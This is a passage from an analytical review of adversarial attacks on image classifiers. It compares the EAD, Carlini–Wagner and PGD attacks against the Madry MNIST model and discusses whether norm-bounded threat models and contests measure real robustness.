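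EAD's advantage in L1 was larger on colour photographs. On ImageNet, whose images have far more pixels than MNIST digits, its average L1 distortion under the L1 rule was 40.9, compared with 232.2 for Carlini–Wagner. The iterative attacks used about 10,000 gradients per image but divided these among 1,000 budgets, with only ten steps each, so longer runs might have narrowed the gap.

This comparison does not support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that L2 and L-infinity are insufficient for evaluating robustness. They based it on EAD succeeding every time despite its large distortion in those norms. But the L-infinity attack also succeeded every time, with an average peak distortion of 0.227, so an evaluation using L-infinity would have shown that this undefended network was fragile. Supporting the conclusion would require a model that resists one kind of attack but not the other.

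The elastic-net paper tests its attack on a model defended by defensive distillation. The defender trains one network, then trains a second of the same size on the first one's probabilities instead of the labels. During training, both networks divide their logits by a constant called the temperature, here 100. The defender removes the division when using the second network, which leaves its logits about 100 times larger than normal. Its probabilities are then so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero on a computer.

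Attacks that rely on this gradient fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby, a problem known as gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner had already broken the defence with a loss computed from logits. EAD uses the same loss and also succeeded every time it attacked distilled networks directly.

The transfer test was harder. Chen and colleagues built examples on an undefended MNIST network and used them on the distilled one, again with random target classes. The share that the distilled network assigned to the target class depended strongly on $\kappa$:

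| Confidence $\kappa$ | Carlini–Wagner | EAD, elastic-net rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 8.4% |
| 20 | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| 30 | 78.1% | 76.3% |
| 40 | 87.4% | 95.2% |
| 50 | 80.6% | 98.6% |
| 60 | 67.9% | 90.0% |

EAD's best success rate was nearly 99%, about 11 points above Carlini–Wagner's best. At lower confidence, EAD had no consistent lead, and at $\kappa = 20$ it was clearly behind. Much of the difference between the best results came from difficult targets. For the hardest wrong class, EAD reached 87.0% and Carlini–Wagner 30.5%. Both attacks succeed less often when $\kappa$ is too high, because the search often fails to find any image that fools the source network by the required margin.

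At $\kappa = 40$, EAD's successful examples transferred more often than Carlini–Wagner's despite having less L1 and L2 distortion, so larger changes do not explain its lead. But both attacks needed large distortions to transfer. EAD's 98.6% transfer success rate came with an average L1 distortion of 66.2, nearly four times what it needed to fool an undefended network directly. The largest change to any pixel averaged 0.978, so the typical example changed at least one pixel by almost its full range.

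The iterative gradient attacks transferred less than 2% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they transfer poorly, because Chen and colleagues gave each one only the smallest budget that fooled the source network. EAD did no better at the comparable setting, $\kappa = 0$. Sharma and Chen later corrected the comparison in their attack on the Madry model by tuning the budget of the gradient attacks as well.

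It is less certain why EAD transfers better. Chen and colleagues credit the shrinkage step, which they say makes the attack a more robust version of Carlini–Wagner by removing small changes. Small changes may well exploit quirks of the source network that the target does not share, but Chen and colleagues did not test that explanation separately.

Their last experiment was a form of adversarial training. They attacked each of 1,000 training images towards all nine wrong classes, added the resulting 9,000 examples to the training set with correct labels, and retrained the network. They did this with EAD examples, with Carlini–Wagner examples and with both. Every retrained network kept at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images. Both attacks still succeeded every time against random targets, but they had to change the images more. EAD under the L1 rule needed an average L1 distortion of 14.11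 against the original network, 17.04 after training on EAD examples, 15.49 after training on Carlini–Wagner examples and 16.83 after training on both.

Chen and colleagues took the results of joint training as a sign that L1 examples complement L2 examples. But the gains over training on one kind were small, and joint training did slightly worse than training on EAD examples alone when measured by EAD's L1 distortion. All of these networks trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples made in advance, whereas Mądry's group made new ones against the current weights for every batch. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how well the Madry model would resist EAD.

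## The transfer experiment against the Madry model

Sharma and Chen tested EAD on the Madry model. As in the contest, their attacker does not know the model's weights and has to build each adversarial example on other networks, but may change a pixel by more than the contest's limit of 0.3.

### Source networks, attacks and settings

The experiment used 1,000 images from the MNIST test set. The source networks had the same architecture as the Madry model but were trained in the ordinary way. Sharma and Chen built adversarial examples on a single source network in one version and on three at once in another. They then tested the examples on the Madry model, in both untargeted and targeted attacks.

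Two of the four attacks in the experiment, PGD and the iterative fast gradient method, work within an L-infinity budget. Both ran for 40 steps at each of ten budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, but only PGD started from a random point.

The two attacks used different step sizes, which affects how much distortion each causes. PGD moved each pixel by a twentieth of the budget at every step, so a pixel that started at one end of its permitted range could still reach the other. The iterative gradient attack moved each pixel by a fortieth of the budget, so a pixel could use up its budget only if all 40 steps moved it in the same direction.

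The other two attacks, Carlini–Wagner and EAD, minimize distortion rather than working within a fixed budget. Sharma and Chen ran both at confidence levels $\kappa$ of 10, 30, 50 and 70, and ran EAD with $\beta$ at 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Both attacks used 9,000 iterations per image, compared with 40 for PGD at any one budget.

For PGD and the iterative gradient attack, the tables list the lowest budget that gave the highest success rate. This rule considers distortion only when budgets tie on success rate. If PGD had fooled the model on 99.8% of images at a budget of 0.5 and 99.9% at 0.8, the tables would list only 0.8. Tuning a budget or a confidence level this way also requires feedback from the target, so an attacker who cannot query the target could not do it.

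### Results with three source networks

EAD nearly always fooled the Madry model once $\kappa$ was high enough. These are Sharma and Chen's untargeted results with three source networks and $\beta = 0.01$, with an estimate in the last column of how many pixels carry the change:

| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Pixels (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, $\kappa = 10$ | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 | 53 |
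| EAD, $\kappa = 30$ | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 | 67 |
| EAD, $\kappa = 50$ | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 | 98 |
| EAD, $\kappa = 70$ | 99.8% | 90.8 | 7.72 | 1.00 | 138 |
| PGD, budget 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 | 415 |

The estimate divides the square of the L1 distortion by the square of the L2 distortion:

$$n \approx \frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

If $n$ pixels all change by the same amount $a$, L1 is $na$ and squared L2 is $na^2$, so the formula gives exactly $n$. If the changes are unequal, it gives less than the number of altered pixels, because tiny changes add little to the result. For example, an attack that changes one pixel by 1 and a hundred others by 0.01 alters 101 pixels, but the formula gives about 4. The formula is therefore a better guide than L0 to how concentrated a change is.

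The figures in the table are rough because they use average distortions instead of each image's distortion. The averages also cover only successful examples, so at $\kappa = 10$ they leave out about 60% of the images, some of which may have needed larger changes.

Even so, the difference is too large for averaging to explain. EAD at $\kappa = 10$ is roughly equivalent to changing 53 pixels (7% of the image) by 0.36 each. PGD at a budget of 0.8 is roughly equivalent to changing 415 pixels (more than half the image) by 0.65 each. The two attacks have the same average L-infinity distortion, but PGD's L1 distortion is 14 times as large and its L2 distortion 5 times as large. For comparison with the L1 distortions, the pixel values of an average MNIST digit add up to about 100.

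PGD's 99.9% success rate is weak evidence about the Madry model, because a budget of 0.8 is more than enough to turn every image the same grey.

The attacks differed more in the targeted test. These are the best targeted success rates that Sharma and Chen reported for each attack, with $\beta = 0.01$ for EAD:

| Attack | One source network | Three source networks |
|---|---|---|
| EAD | 82.7% | 98.5% |
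| Carlini–Wagner | 75.8% | 92.9% |
| Iterative gradient | 39.2% | 75.1% |
| PGD | 41.2% | 68.5% |

Strong noise may be enough to make the Madry model misclassify an image, but not enough to produce the specific wrong answer the attacker wants. This would explain why PGD did well in the untargeted test and much worse in the targeted one.

EAD reached its 98.5% success rate at $\kappa = 50$, with an average L1 distortion of 93.5, close to the total ink in a typical digit. Raising $\kappa$ to 70 cut the rate to 67.2%, perhaps because the search more often failed to find an example with so large a margin. Chen and colleagues had suggested the same explanation for their own transfer test. It also fits the single-source results, where the attack has to reach the margin on only one network and EAD's success rate was still rising at $\kappa = 70$.

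### Results with one source network

EAD transferred much less reliably from a single source network. Its untargeted success rate was 11.8% at $\kappa = 10$, 44.9% at 30, 81.0% at 50 and 94.7% at 70. The corresponding rates for Carlini–Wagner were 1.8%, 8.5%, 46.9% and 89.7%. At a budget of 0.7, PGD reached 99.7% and the iterative gradient attack 99.3%, so both had higher success rates than EAD. Sharma and Chen acknowledge this, but cite the gradient attacks' L1 and L2 distortions as evidence that people could see the changes.

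Using three source networks instead of one helped EAD partly by making the changes larger. At $\kappa = 10$, average L1 distortion rose from 10.9 to 19.2 and average L2 distortion from 1.86 to 2.64. But size does not explain the whole improvement. With three sources and $\kappa = 30$, EAD fooled the Madry model on 94.5% of images, with an L1 distortion of 34.3 and an L2 distortion of 4.19. With one source and $\kappa = 50$, it fooled the model on only 81.0%, even though distortion was higher, at 41.9 in L1 and 4.32 in L2. A change that fools three networks with different weights presumably relies less on features specific to any one of them.

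Sharma and Chen also noticed that EAD's single-source examples had lower average L2 distortion than Carlini–Wagner's at $\kappa$ of 50 and above. They had not expected this, because Carlini–Wagner minimises L2 alone, while EAD minimises a mixture of L1 and L2. The pattern appears only in the targeted test, where the averages at $\kappa = 70$ were 7.23 for EAD and 7.50 for Carlini–Wagner. In the untargeted test, EAD had the higher L2 distortion at every confidence level. The targeted result may not mean much, because each average covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, and those images may differ between the two attacks.

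### What the L1 penalty contributes

By raising $\beta$, the attacker makes EAD concentrate its changes in fewer pixels. In the untargeted test with three source networks, this mattered a great deal at low confidence and hardly at all at high confidence:

| $\beta$ | Success at $\kappa = 10$ | L1 at $\kappa = 10$ | L2 at $\kappa = 10$ | L-infinity at $\kappa = 10$ | Success at $\kappa = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
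| 0.0001 | 5.7% | 23.5 | 1.80 | 0.49 | 98.9% |
| 0.001 | 14.1% | 20.7 | 2.09 | 0.62 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 | 99.6% |

At $\kappa = 10$, success rose sevenfold while L1 distortion fell by almost a fifth. Sharma and Chen concluded that minimising L1 matters more than minimising L2 or L-infinity for making transferable examples with little visual distortion. But L2 rose by 47% and L-infinity by 64% over the same range. We cannot determine from the figures for $\kappa = 10$ alone whether the examples transferred better because their total change was smaller or because their largest changes were bigger.

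The L1 penalty looks more useful when attacks are compared at similar success rates. With one source network, EAD reached 81.0% with $\beta = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 50$, but needed $\kappa = 70$ to reach 84.6% with $\beta = 0.0001$. The examples made with the larger $\beta$ were more concentrated. They had about half the L1 distortion (41.9 compared with 81.2) and less L2 distortion (4.32 compared with 5.06), so concentrating the change made each unit of distortion more effective in both norms.

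The thresholds in the Madry model's first layer could explain this, because they would filter out many small changes that help fool an undefended network. With a higher $\beta$, EAD discards small changes and has to reach the same margin with large ones, which are more likely to pass the thresholds. If this is right, the benefit of L1 at low confidence comes partly from this network's particular defense. Sharma and Chen did not test this explanation. Doing so would require a defended network without such thresholds.

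The L1 penalty does not explain EAD's lead over Carlini–Wagner in every test. In the targeted test with three source networks, EAD reached 98.5% with $\beta = 0.01$, while Carlini–Wagner's best rate was 92.9%. But EAD reached 98.7% at the same confidence with a $\beta$ one hundred times smaller. The two attacks also use different search algorithms, which may explain some of the gap. With a single source network, the penalty does seem to matter. EAD's targeted success at $\kappa = 50$ was 67.2% with $\beta = 0.01$ and 36.8% with $\beta = 0.0001$, while Carlini–Wagner reached 51.5%.

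An attacker also doesn't need L1 to fool the Madry model. Carlini–Wagner, which minimises L2 alone, had an untargeted success rate of 99.1% with three source networks. EAD's rate of 99.6% at $\kappa = 50$ is a difference of five images out of 1,000, which is too small to show which norm is better. Both attacks can change a pixel by more than 0.3, and both penalise large overall changes.

### The visual comparison

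Sharma and Chen say that EAD's examples have "minimal visual distortion" despite their high L-infinity distortion. They base this on their own inspection of selected images and did not ask other people to judge the images. Both had helped design EAD, so they were not neutral. Their judgment may still be right, but readers can check it only against the published figures.

For untargeted attacks, they compared EAD examples made at $\kappa = 10$ with PGD examples made with a budget of 0.8, EAD's average L-infinity distortion at that confidence. They found the PGD images far more distorted. For targeted attacks, EAD's average was 0.876, so they showed PGD examples at both 0.8 and 0.9. They reached the same conclusion, but noted that EAD needed more distortion than in the untargeted case.

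The choice of $\kappa = 10$ matters because most attacks at that setting fail. EAD fooled the Madry model on 39.9% of images in the untargeted test and 27.4% in the targeted one. The success rates above 98% come from $\kappa = 50$, where untargeted L1 distortion is three times as large and nearly every image has at least one pixel that changes by the full range from 0 to 1. Sharma and Chen do not show those images, although they say that a higher $\kappa$ improves transfer but reduces visual quality. Their evidence that the visual changes are small therefore comes from different images than their evidence that the attack almost always succeeds.

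In earlier experiments, where attacks only had to fool an undefended network directly, Chen and colleagues described adversarial photographs from CIFAR10 and ImageNet as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but said only that MNIST images from the iterative gradient attack were blurrier than those from EAD and Carlini–Wagner. EAD's average L1 distortion on MNIST in those experiments was 17.4, not much below the 19.2 of the untargeted transfer examples at $\kappa = 10$. At least some people could probably see the distortion in the transfer examples.

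Comparing the images at equal L-infinity distortion also favours EAD, because EAD minimises the total change to an image while PGD limits only the largest change to any pixel. PGD's images will therefore usually look worse. A fairer test would have included gradient attacks with an L1 or L2 limit, or searched for the smallest L-infinity limit at which the attack fooled the model on each image.

PGD's random start and larger steps add L1 distortion without making the attack noticeably more successful. On an all-black image, a random start with a budget of 0.8 would cause an L1 distortion of about 157 before PGD took its first step, since half of the pixels would rise by 0.4 on average and the rest would stay at 0. In the single-source untargeted test, PGD and the iterative gradient attack had the same L-infinity distortion of 0.7. PGD's L1 distortion was 237.1, almost half as much again as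 the other attack's 160.8, but PGD fooled the Madry model on only four more images out of 1,000.

At large budgets, PGD's output may no longer count as an adversarial example. Sharma and Chen show a handwritten 1 at all ten budgets and remark that PGD appears to turn it into a 3 at the higher ones, although the distortion makes it hard to be sure. If a person would also read the altered image as a 3, the Madry model is right to call it a 3, but the success rate still counts the image as a success for the attacker. The same problem could affect EAD at high confidence, where the total change approaches the amount of ink in the digit.

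The pictures show that two images with the same L-infinity distortion can look very different. This follows from the definition of the norm, and random noise could illustrate it without an attack on any model. The Madry model's errors on the less distorted images are more informative.

### Comparing the attacks on equal terms

EAD still distorts images less than PGD when their success rates are about equal, but the gap is smaller than in the pictures. At $\kappa = 50$, EAD fooled the Madry model on 99.6% of images and PGD on 99.9%. PGD's average L1 distortion was 4.7 times EAD's, compared with 14 times at $\kappa = 10$, and its L2 distortion was 2.3 times EAD's. The gap is smaller still between EAD and the iterative gradient attack, which adds less unnecessary distortion than PGD. With a single source network, the iterative attack reached a 99.3% success rate with an L1 distortion of 160.8,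 while EAD at $\kappa = 70$ reached 94.7% with 61.7.

EAD compares much better at equal L2 distortion. At $\kappa = 30$ its average was 4.19. If PGD's L2 distortion grows roughly in proportion to its budget, PGD would reach that figure at a budget of about 0.25, which the contest would have allowed. PGD examples of that size rarely transferred. On the contest leaderboard in *MNIST challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), PGD examples built on an undefended network at the full budget of 0.3 produced an error rate of only about 3%, which includes images the model would have got wrong without any attack. EAD at $\kappa = 30$ fooled the model on 94.5%. (The comparison is approximate, since the contest entry used one source network and all 10,000 test images.)

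This supports Mądry and colleagues' claim for their defence and part of Sharma and Chen's conclusion. An alteration of this size has little effect on the Madry model when it is spread over the image so that no pixel changes by more than 0.3. If the attacker concentrates the same L2 distortion in fewer pixels, the model usually misclassifies the image. An evaluation limited to L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 cannot detect this weakness.

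Sharma and Chen recommend that researchers study adversarial examples using L1 or L2 as well as L-infinity, and include the additional norms in adversarial training and attack detection. Their results justify testing defences with attacks that minimise L1 or L2. The results do not show that L1 is a better choice than L2, since an evaluation with the Carlini–Wagner attack would have exposed the same weakness. They also come from only one defended network and one set of simple images.

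The experiment also does not show how small a change would fool the Madry model. EAD could not use that model's gradients, so it had to produce examples that undefended networks misclassified by large margins. An attacker who had the Madry model's weights could search for an example directly and might need much less distortion than the 34.3 in L1 or 4.19 in L2 reported for the transfer attack.

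## Whether an attack outside the stated limit counts against a defence

Mądry and colleagues claimed robustness only to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. In Sharma and Chen's EAD examples, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.8 or more, so the attack does not contradict the claim. Carlini and colleagues argue more generally that an attack must stay within the threat model the designers stated if it is to break their defence. Suppose the designers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L2 distortion of 2.8, so an attack that did this would not break the defence, even though each pixel changes only slightly. The result would still be worth publishing, because it may show that the defence has little practical use.

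Carlini and colleagues cite Sharma and Chen's paper as an example of useful work outside the stated limit. Two of the nine people who wrote these guidelines, Mądry and Dimitris Tsipras, also helped to build the defence. A later survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), repeats the rule and says that "fair attackers" must follow the stated threat model exactly.

Sharma and Chen concede that a model trained at 0.3 should be expected to do badly against PGD with a larger budget, and they tried to train one that would do better. When they trained with a budget of 0.4, their network classified only 11.35% of images correctly, whether or not PGD had altered them. Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test images are 1s, so the network had probably learned to label every image a 1. At least with this network and training method, Mądry's group could not have covered EAD's changes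 by claiming a larger L-infinity budget.

Whether an attack outside the limit counts against the defence depends on what the limit is for. It can be a full description of what an attacker is able to do, a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", or a shared standard for comparing methods. Mądry and colleagues give some support to each reading. They open their paper with self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, justify the permitted changes by how people see images, and invite other researchers to a contest with fixed rules.

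### The budget as a stand-in for what people see

Mądry and colleagues are most explicit about perception. They choose the permitted set of changes "so that it captures perceptual similarity between images". If that is the purpose of the limit, an attack outside the limit matters whenever the altered image still looks like the original. The fault is then in the choice of permitted changes, and the training method may have worked as intended.

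Sharma and Chen criticise the choice of an L-infinity limit. Mądry and colleagues had already left fuller notions of similarity to future research, and Sharma and Chen add that this omission matters for Mądry and colleagues' model. Their argument depends on their own judgement that the distortion is small.

The result also shows why some of Mądry and colleagues' broader statements shouldn't be read too broadly. They write that a network robust to PGD will withstand "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches". In context, this refers to different ways of searching the permitted set. Taken literally, it would mean that the model resists the Carlini–Wagner attack, which already existed, but that attack fooled the model on 99.1% of images when allowed to exceed the limit of 0.3.

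Under this reading, judging whether an outside attack is fair requires somebody to look at the image as well as the distortion figures. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows two altered photographs with the same L2 distortion. In one the change is imperceptible, and in the other it alters what the photograph depicts. According to the paper, the same problem should arise in any dataset with small objects, since a change with little L2 distortion can cover a small object completely. The paper also cites an L-infinity case in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, while random noise of the same size had no meaning.

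### The budget as a description of the attacker

Sharma and Chen also object that the 0.3 rule "imposes an unrealistic constraint on the attacker". They do not describe a realistic attacker, but Gilmer and colleagues went looking for one. For each kind of attacker in their range, from the most constrained to the least, they tried to find a real product or service to attack:

| Type of input | What the attacker must achieve | Example |
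|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Nobody can tell a given input from its altered version | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | The content of a given input survives | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that seems real | Entering a building in disguise, past face recognition and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
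| Unconstrained input | Anything that works | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The pirate's viewers want to see the match and will put up with cropping or a wide border. The guards do not know what the banned person normally looks like, so they have no original to compare with the disguise. A spammer never starts from somebody else's image. Subtlety may help some attackers, for example by delaying discovery, but Gilmer and colleagues found no attacker who would have to give up if a subtle change failed.

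They also examined the scenarios that defence papers use to justify small perturbations. In the most common one, an attacker makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. The attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. In another, the attacker alters a number plate to fool traffic cameras. People may review the photographs, so a spray that makes the plate unreadable to both people and cameras would work better.

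An even simpler attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images makes this attack easier. The Madry model misclassifies 1.2% of unaltered digits, compared with 0.8% for the same network with ordinary training.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues about how much weight to give such errors. In his view, it matters more whether attackers can find and repeat an error easily, and designers should weigh the two kinds of accuracy by how often they expect an attack. Published figures for the Madry model allow a rough calculation. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that come from an attacker who stays within 0.3. The best known attack leaves the model with 88.0% accuracy, while the undefended network falls to 6.4% under even a single-step attack.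 The defence therefore improves overall accuracy if

$$q\,(88.0 - 6.4) > (1 - q)(99.2 - 98.8)$$

which holds once $q$ exceeds about 0.5%, or one input in 200. The price in ordinary accuracy is small, then, provided the attacker obeys the limit. For a different defence and dataset, Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which the threshold is 7.1%.

They also tested the Madry model against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable. Their attack left alone every pixel brighter than 0.7 and every pixel within two horizontal or vertical steps of such a pixel, and altered the rest of the background freely. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also worked well, with a median of six attempts before the model made a mistake. This attack needed no knowledge of the model's weights, architecture or training data.

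These results support Sharma and Chen's claim that the 0.3 limit is unrealistic, but they undermine the proposed remedy of adding L1 or L2 to an evaluation. The background changes are large in every norm, and a ball big enough to include them would also include images of other digits. An attacker who only needs a readable digit has no more reason to keep L1 small than to keep L-infinity small, and would gain little from the low visual distortion of EAD's examples.

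### Small-norm robustness as a first step

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits are "highly limited" as models of real threats, but defend them partly because a precise limit makes a claim testable. For example, anyone could have refuted the claim that the Madry model was robust within a limit of 0.3 by submitting images, but years of attempts lowered its accuracy only to 88.00%.

Their other argument is that a model which fails within a small norm limit will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too. Write $S$ for the changes within the limit and $T$ for the changes a real attacker can make. If $T$ includes everything in $S$, then

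$$\text{robust accuracy over } T \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy over } S$$

because the attacker can always fall back on a change from $S$. This fits an attacker who can set each pixel directly and only has to keep a digit readable. It fits less well when $T$ leaves out much of $S$. Someone putting stickers on a road sign cannot adjust every pixel in the camera's image, and a malware author cannot change a program's features at will without breaking the program.

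The Madry model's 88.00% accuracy under the L-infinity limit sets a maximum for its accuracy against an attacker with more freedom, but no minimum. Gilmer and colleagues' background attack shows that this accuracy can fall to zero. Robustness within the limit can therefore be necessary for full robustness, even though improving it may not bring full robustness any closer.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow's group originally meant norm-limited examples as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would generalise. By 2018, the best methods essentially trained on the toy problem's own measure and did not seem to generalise, a point for which Gilmer and colleagues cite Sharma and Chen. The transfer experiment is evidence against the hope of generalisation, but it does not contradict the narrower claim about 0.3. Goodfellow added that research on small perturbations can still be worthwhile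 as basic research into neural networks.

Carlini and colleagues' rule does not excuse a badly chosen limit. Their checklist asks researchers to justify any norm bound and, if they claim a security benefit, to model some real adversary. Their paper says the right measure depends on the task, and suggests that L0 may suit inputs with binary features better than L-infinity. MNIST pixels are nearly binary, so this advice gives some support to critics of the 0.3 limit. If researchers present a defence as robust in general, Carlini and colleagues also recommend testing it with rotations, shifts, common image corruptions and random noise, but they list adversarial training among the methods that claim robustness only to one specific threat model.

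### Contests with and without a fixed limit

A budget used to compare defences only has to be the same for everyone. An attack that exceeds it does not change the ranking under the rules, although it may show that the ranking is a poor guide to anything else. Organisers of two later contests tried to avoid this problem by removing the fixed budget.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, proposed a contest for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which attackers looked for the smallest L2 change that would fool a model. The images were small colour photographs in 200 classes. An attack could submit up to 1,000 images of its own for each photograph and see the model's chosen label, but not its probabilities or gradients. The score of a model $m$ was

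$$\text{median}_{s}\left[\min_{a \in A_5} \|\hat{s}_a - s\|_2\right]$$

where $s$ is an original image, $A_5$ is the set of the five best attacks, and $\hat{s}_a$ is the adversarial image that attack $a$ found. A higher score was better for the defender. When an attack failed, the organisers recorded the distance to a uniform grey image, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)*.

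This score improves with the distance an attacker has to go, so a model that becomes fragile just beyond some threshold gets no special credit for holding up to that point. But the median hides the weakest cases. The score would stay the same if an attacker found much smaller changes for images already below the median.

*Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the runner-up in the targeted attack track, reports that more than 60 teams took part in the competition. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that its defence won among roughly 2,000 submissions, beating the next best by 11.41% in mean L2 distance.

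EAD could enter such a contest without being penalised for changing a few pixels a lot. But the organisers had replaced one norm with another, and an attack that shifted the image sideways by one pixel would still score badly because, as Gilmer and colleagues note, such a shift is large in any of these norms.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no norm limit. Defenders would build a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would know everything about the model and could submit any image, including an unaltered photograph. An attacker would break a defence with one image that every human judge considered an obvious bird but the model called a bicycle, or the reverse. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules required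 correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images.

| Contest | What attackers may submit | Measure of success | Could an image with a pixel changed by 0.8 count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST challenge | Test images with no pixel changed by more than 0.3 | Model's accuracy | No |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge | Any altered version of a given image | Smallest L2 change that fools the model | Yes, but a larger L2 change scores worse |
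| Bird-or-bicycle | Any image | One confident mistake | Yes, if all judges agree on what it shows |

The bird-or-bicycle rules would settle much of the argument about EAD. Applied to digits, they would allow an EAD example if every judge still read the original digit, and rule out a PGD example that had turned into grey noise. They would also allow Gilmer and colleagues' lines and altered backgrounds.

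Human judging has drawbacks, though. The organisers planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day, and nobody can run PGD over "all images that people would call a bird" to train a defence. The result is also all or nothing, so a model that fails on one strange image in a million scores no better than one that fails constantly. Brown and colleagues planned to open the main contest only after researchers had beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up round.

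### Current benchmarks

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up public leaderboards for defended image classifiers and kept the attack budgets fixed. It had more than 120 evaluations by 2021. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, one leaderboard uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, and another uses an L2 budget of 0.5. For ImageNet, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. A separate leaderboard measures accuracy on ordinary corruptions rather than attacks. Croce and colleagues chose L-infinity and L2 because researchers had studied them most.

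It is harder to establish whether L-infinity is still the default in 2026. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, from December 2025, still defines an attack as a search for the smallest change in some $L_p$ norm and includes a norm budget in its threat model, but the definition does not single out L-infinity. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page of benchmark results, calls the CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard the "canonical benchmark". It lists only three results, with a top robust accuracy of 71.1%, and dates them all to 2026 even though their names refer to papers from 2021 and 2023. These sources show that norm budgets are still in use, but they are weak evidence that L-infinity still dominates.

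Croce and colleagues justify their budgets more modestly than Mądry and colleagues. They require only that no change within the budget should alter an image's true label, and call robustness to such changes "necessary but not sufficient". They also point to uses of robustness outside security, such as making networks easier to interpret or to adapt to new tasks. An attack outside the budget cannot refute this justification, because it does not depend on the budget covering every change a person would overlook. It could be refuted by a change inside the budget that alters the true label. On CIFAR-10, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* cites evidence that L-infinity changes of 25/255, about three times the leaderboard's budget, can reliably fool human labellers.

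## Whether robustness in one norm carries over to others

Mądry and colleagues trained their model only against L-infinity changes but reported that it also withstood large L2 changes. If robustness usually carried over like this, the choice of norm would matter much less, because a defence built for L-infinity would also protect against L1 and L2 attacks.

### What follows from the definitions

For any list of changes $\delta$ to an image of 784 pixels,

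$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{784}\,\|\delta\|_\infty = 28\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The first inequality implies that an alteration with L1 or L2 distortion of at most 0.3 cannot change any pixel by more than 0.3. It therefore lies inside the contest's box, so the model's accuracy against all such alterations is at least as high as its accuracy over the whole box. L-infinity robustness guarantees nothing more in L1 or L2, and this guarantee is weak, since an L2 distortion of 0.3 is only enough to change one pixel by 0.3 or nine pixels by 0.1 each. It guarantees nothing for L0, because flipping a single pixel from black to white takes an image outside the box.

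By the second inequality, no change inside the box has an L2 distortion above 8.4, which is the distortion from changing every pixel by 0.3. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, call this a theoretical upper limit on the L2 robustness of a model trained this way. The limit does not guarantee robustness to every smaller L2 distortion, though it is easy to misread that way. The box extends to 8.4 only at its corners, and changing one pixel by 0.31 gives an L2 distortion of just 0.31 but falls outside the box.

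No classifier could resist every L2 change of up to 8.4. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s, and lists a 7 and a 9 that are 3.21 apart in L2 and a 3 and a 7 that are 4.86 apart. An attacker allowed changes of up to 8.4 could replace one digit with the other. No classifier can resist every change of about 1.6 either, because the image halfway between that 7 and that 9 is that far from each, and a classifier can't label it as both.

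Most L2 changes of moderate size lie inside the L-infinity box. If we move an image by 2 in L2 in a random direction, a typical pixel changes by about 0.07, and there is only about a 2% chance that any pixel changes by more than 0.3. But an attacker can choose to put the whole change into a few pixels, so we can learn little from tests with random noise about how well L-infinity robustness carries over.

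### The L2 claim and the re-test

Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST model with a version of PGD that limits L2 distortion. They reported "quite good accuracy" even at a limit of 4.5, and said that changes of this size could confuse a person. Galloway and colleagues accepted the result and attributed it to how the L-infinity norm relates to the other norms.

PGD can only find adversarial examples that the model's gradients lead to. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, attacked the released model with a wider range of methods, some of them decision-based attacks, which use only the label the model returns for each image. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The Pointwise Attack, which Schott's group invented, adds random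 black and white specks to the image until the model misclassifies it. It then goes through the altered pixels repeatedly, restoring each one if the image stays misclassified, until it can restore no more.

For each image and norm, the group kept the smallest successful change that any attack found. The median of these distances is the distortion at which the model's accuracy falls to 50%. (An image that the model misclassifies without any attack counts as a distance of zero.)

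| Model | Accuracy, unaltered images | Median L-infinity | Median L2 | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
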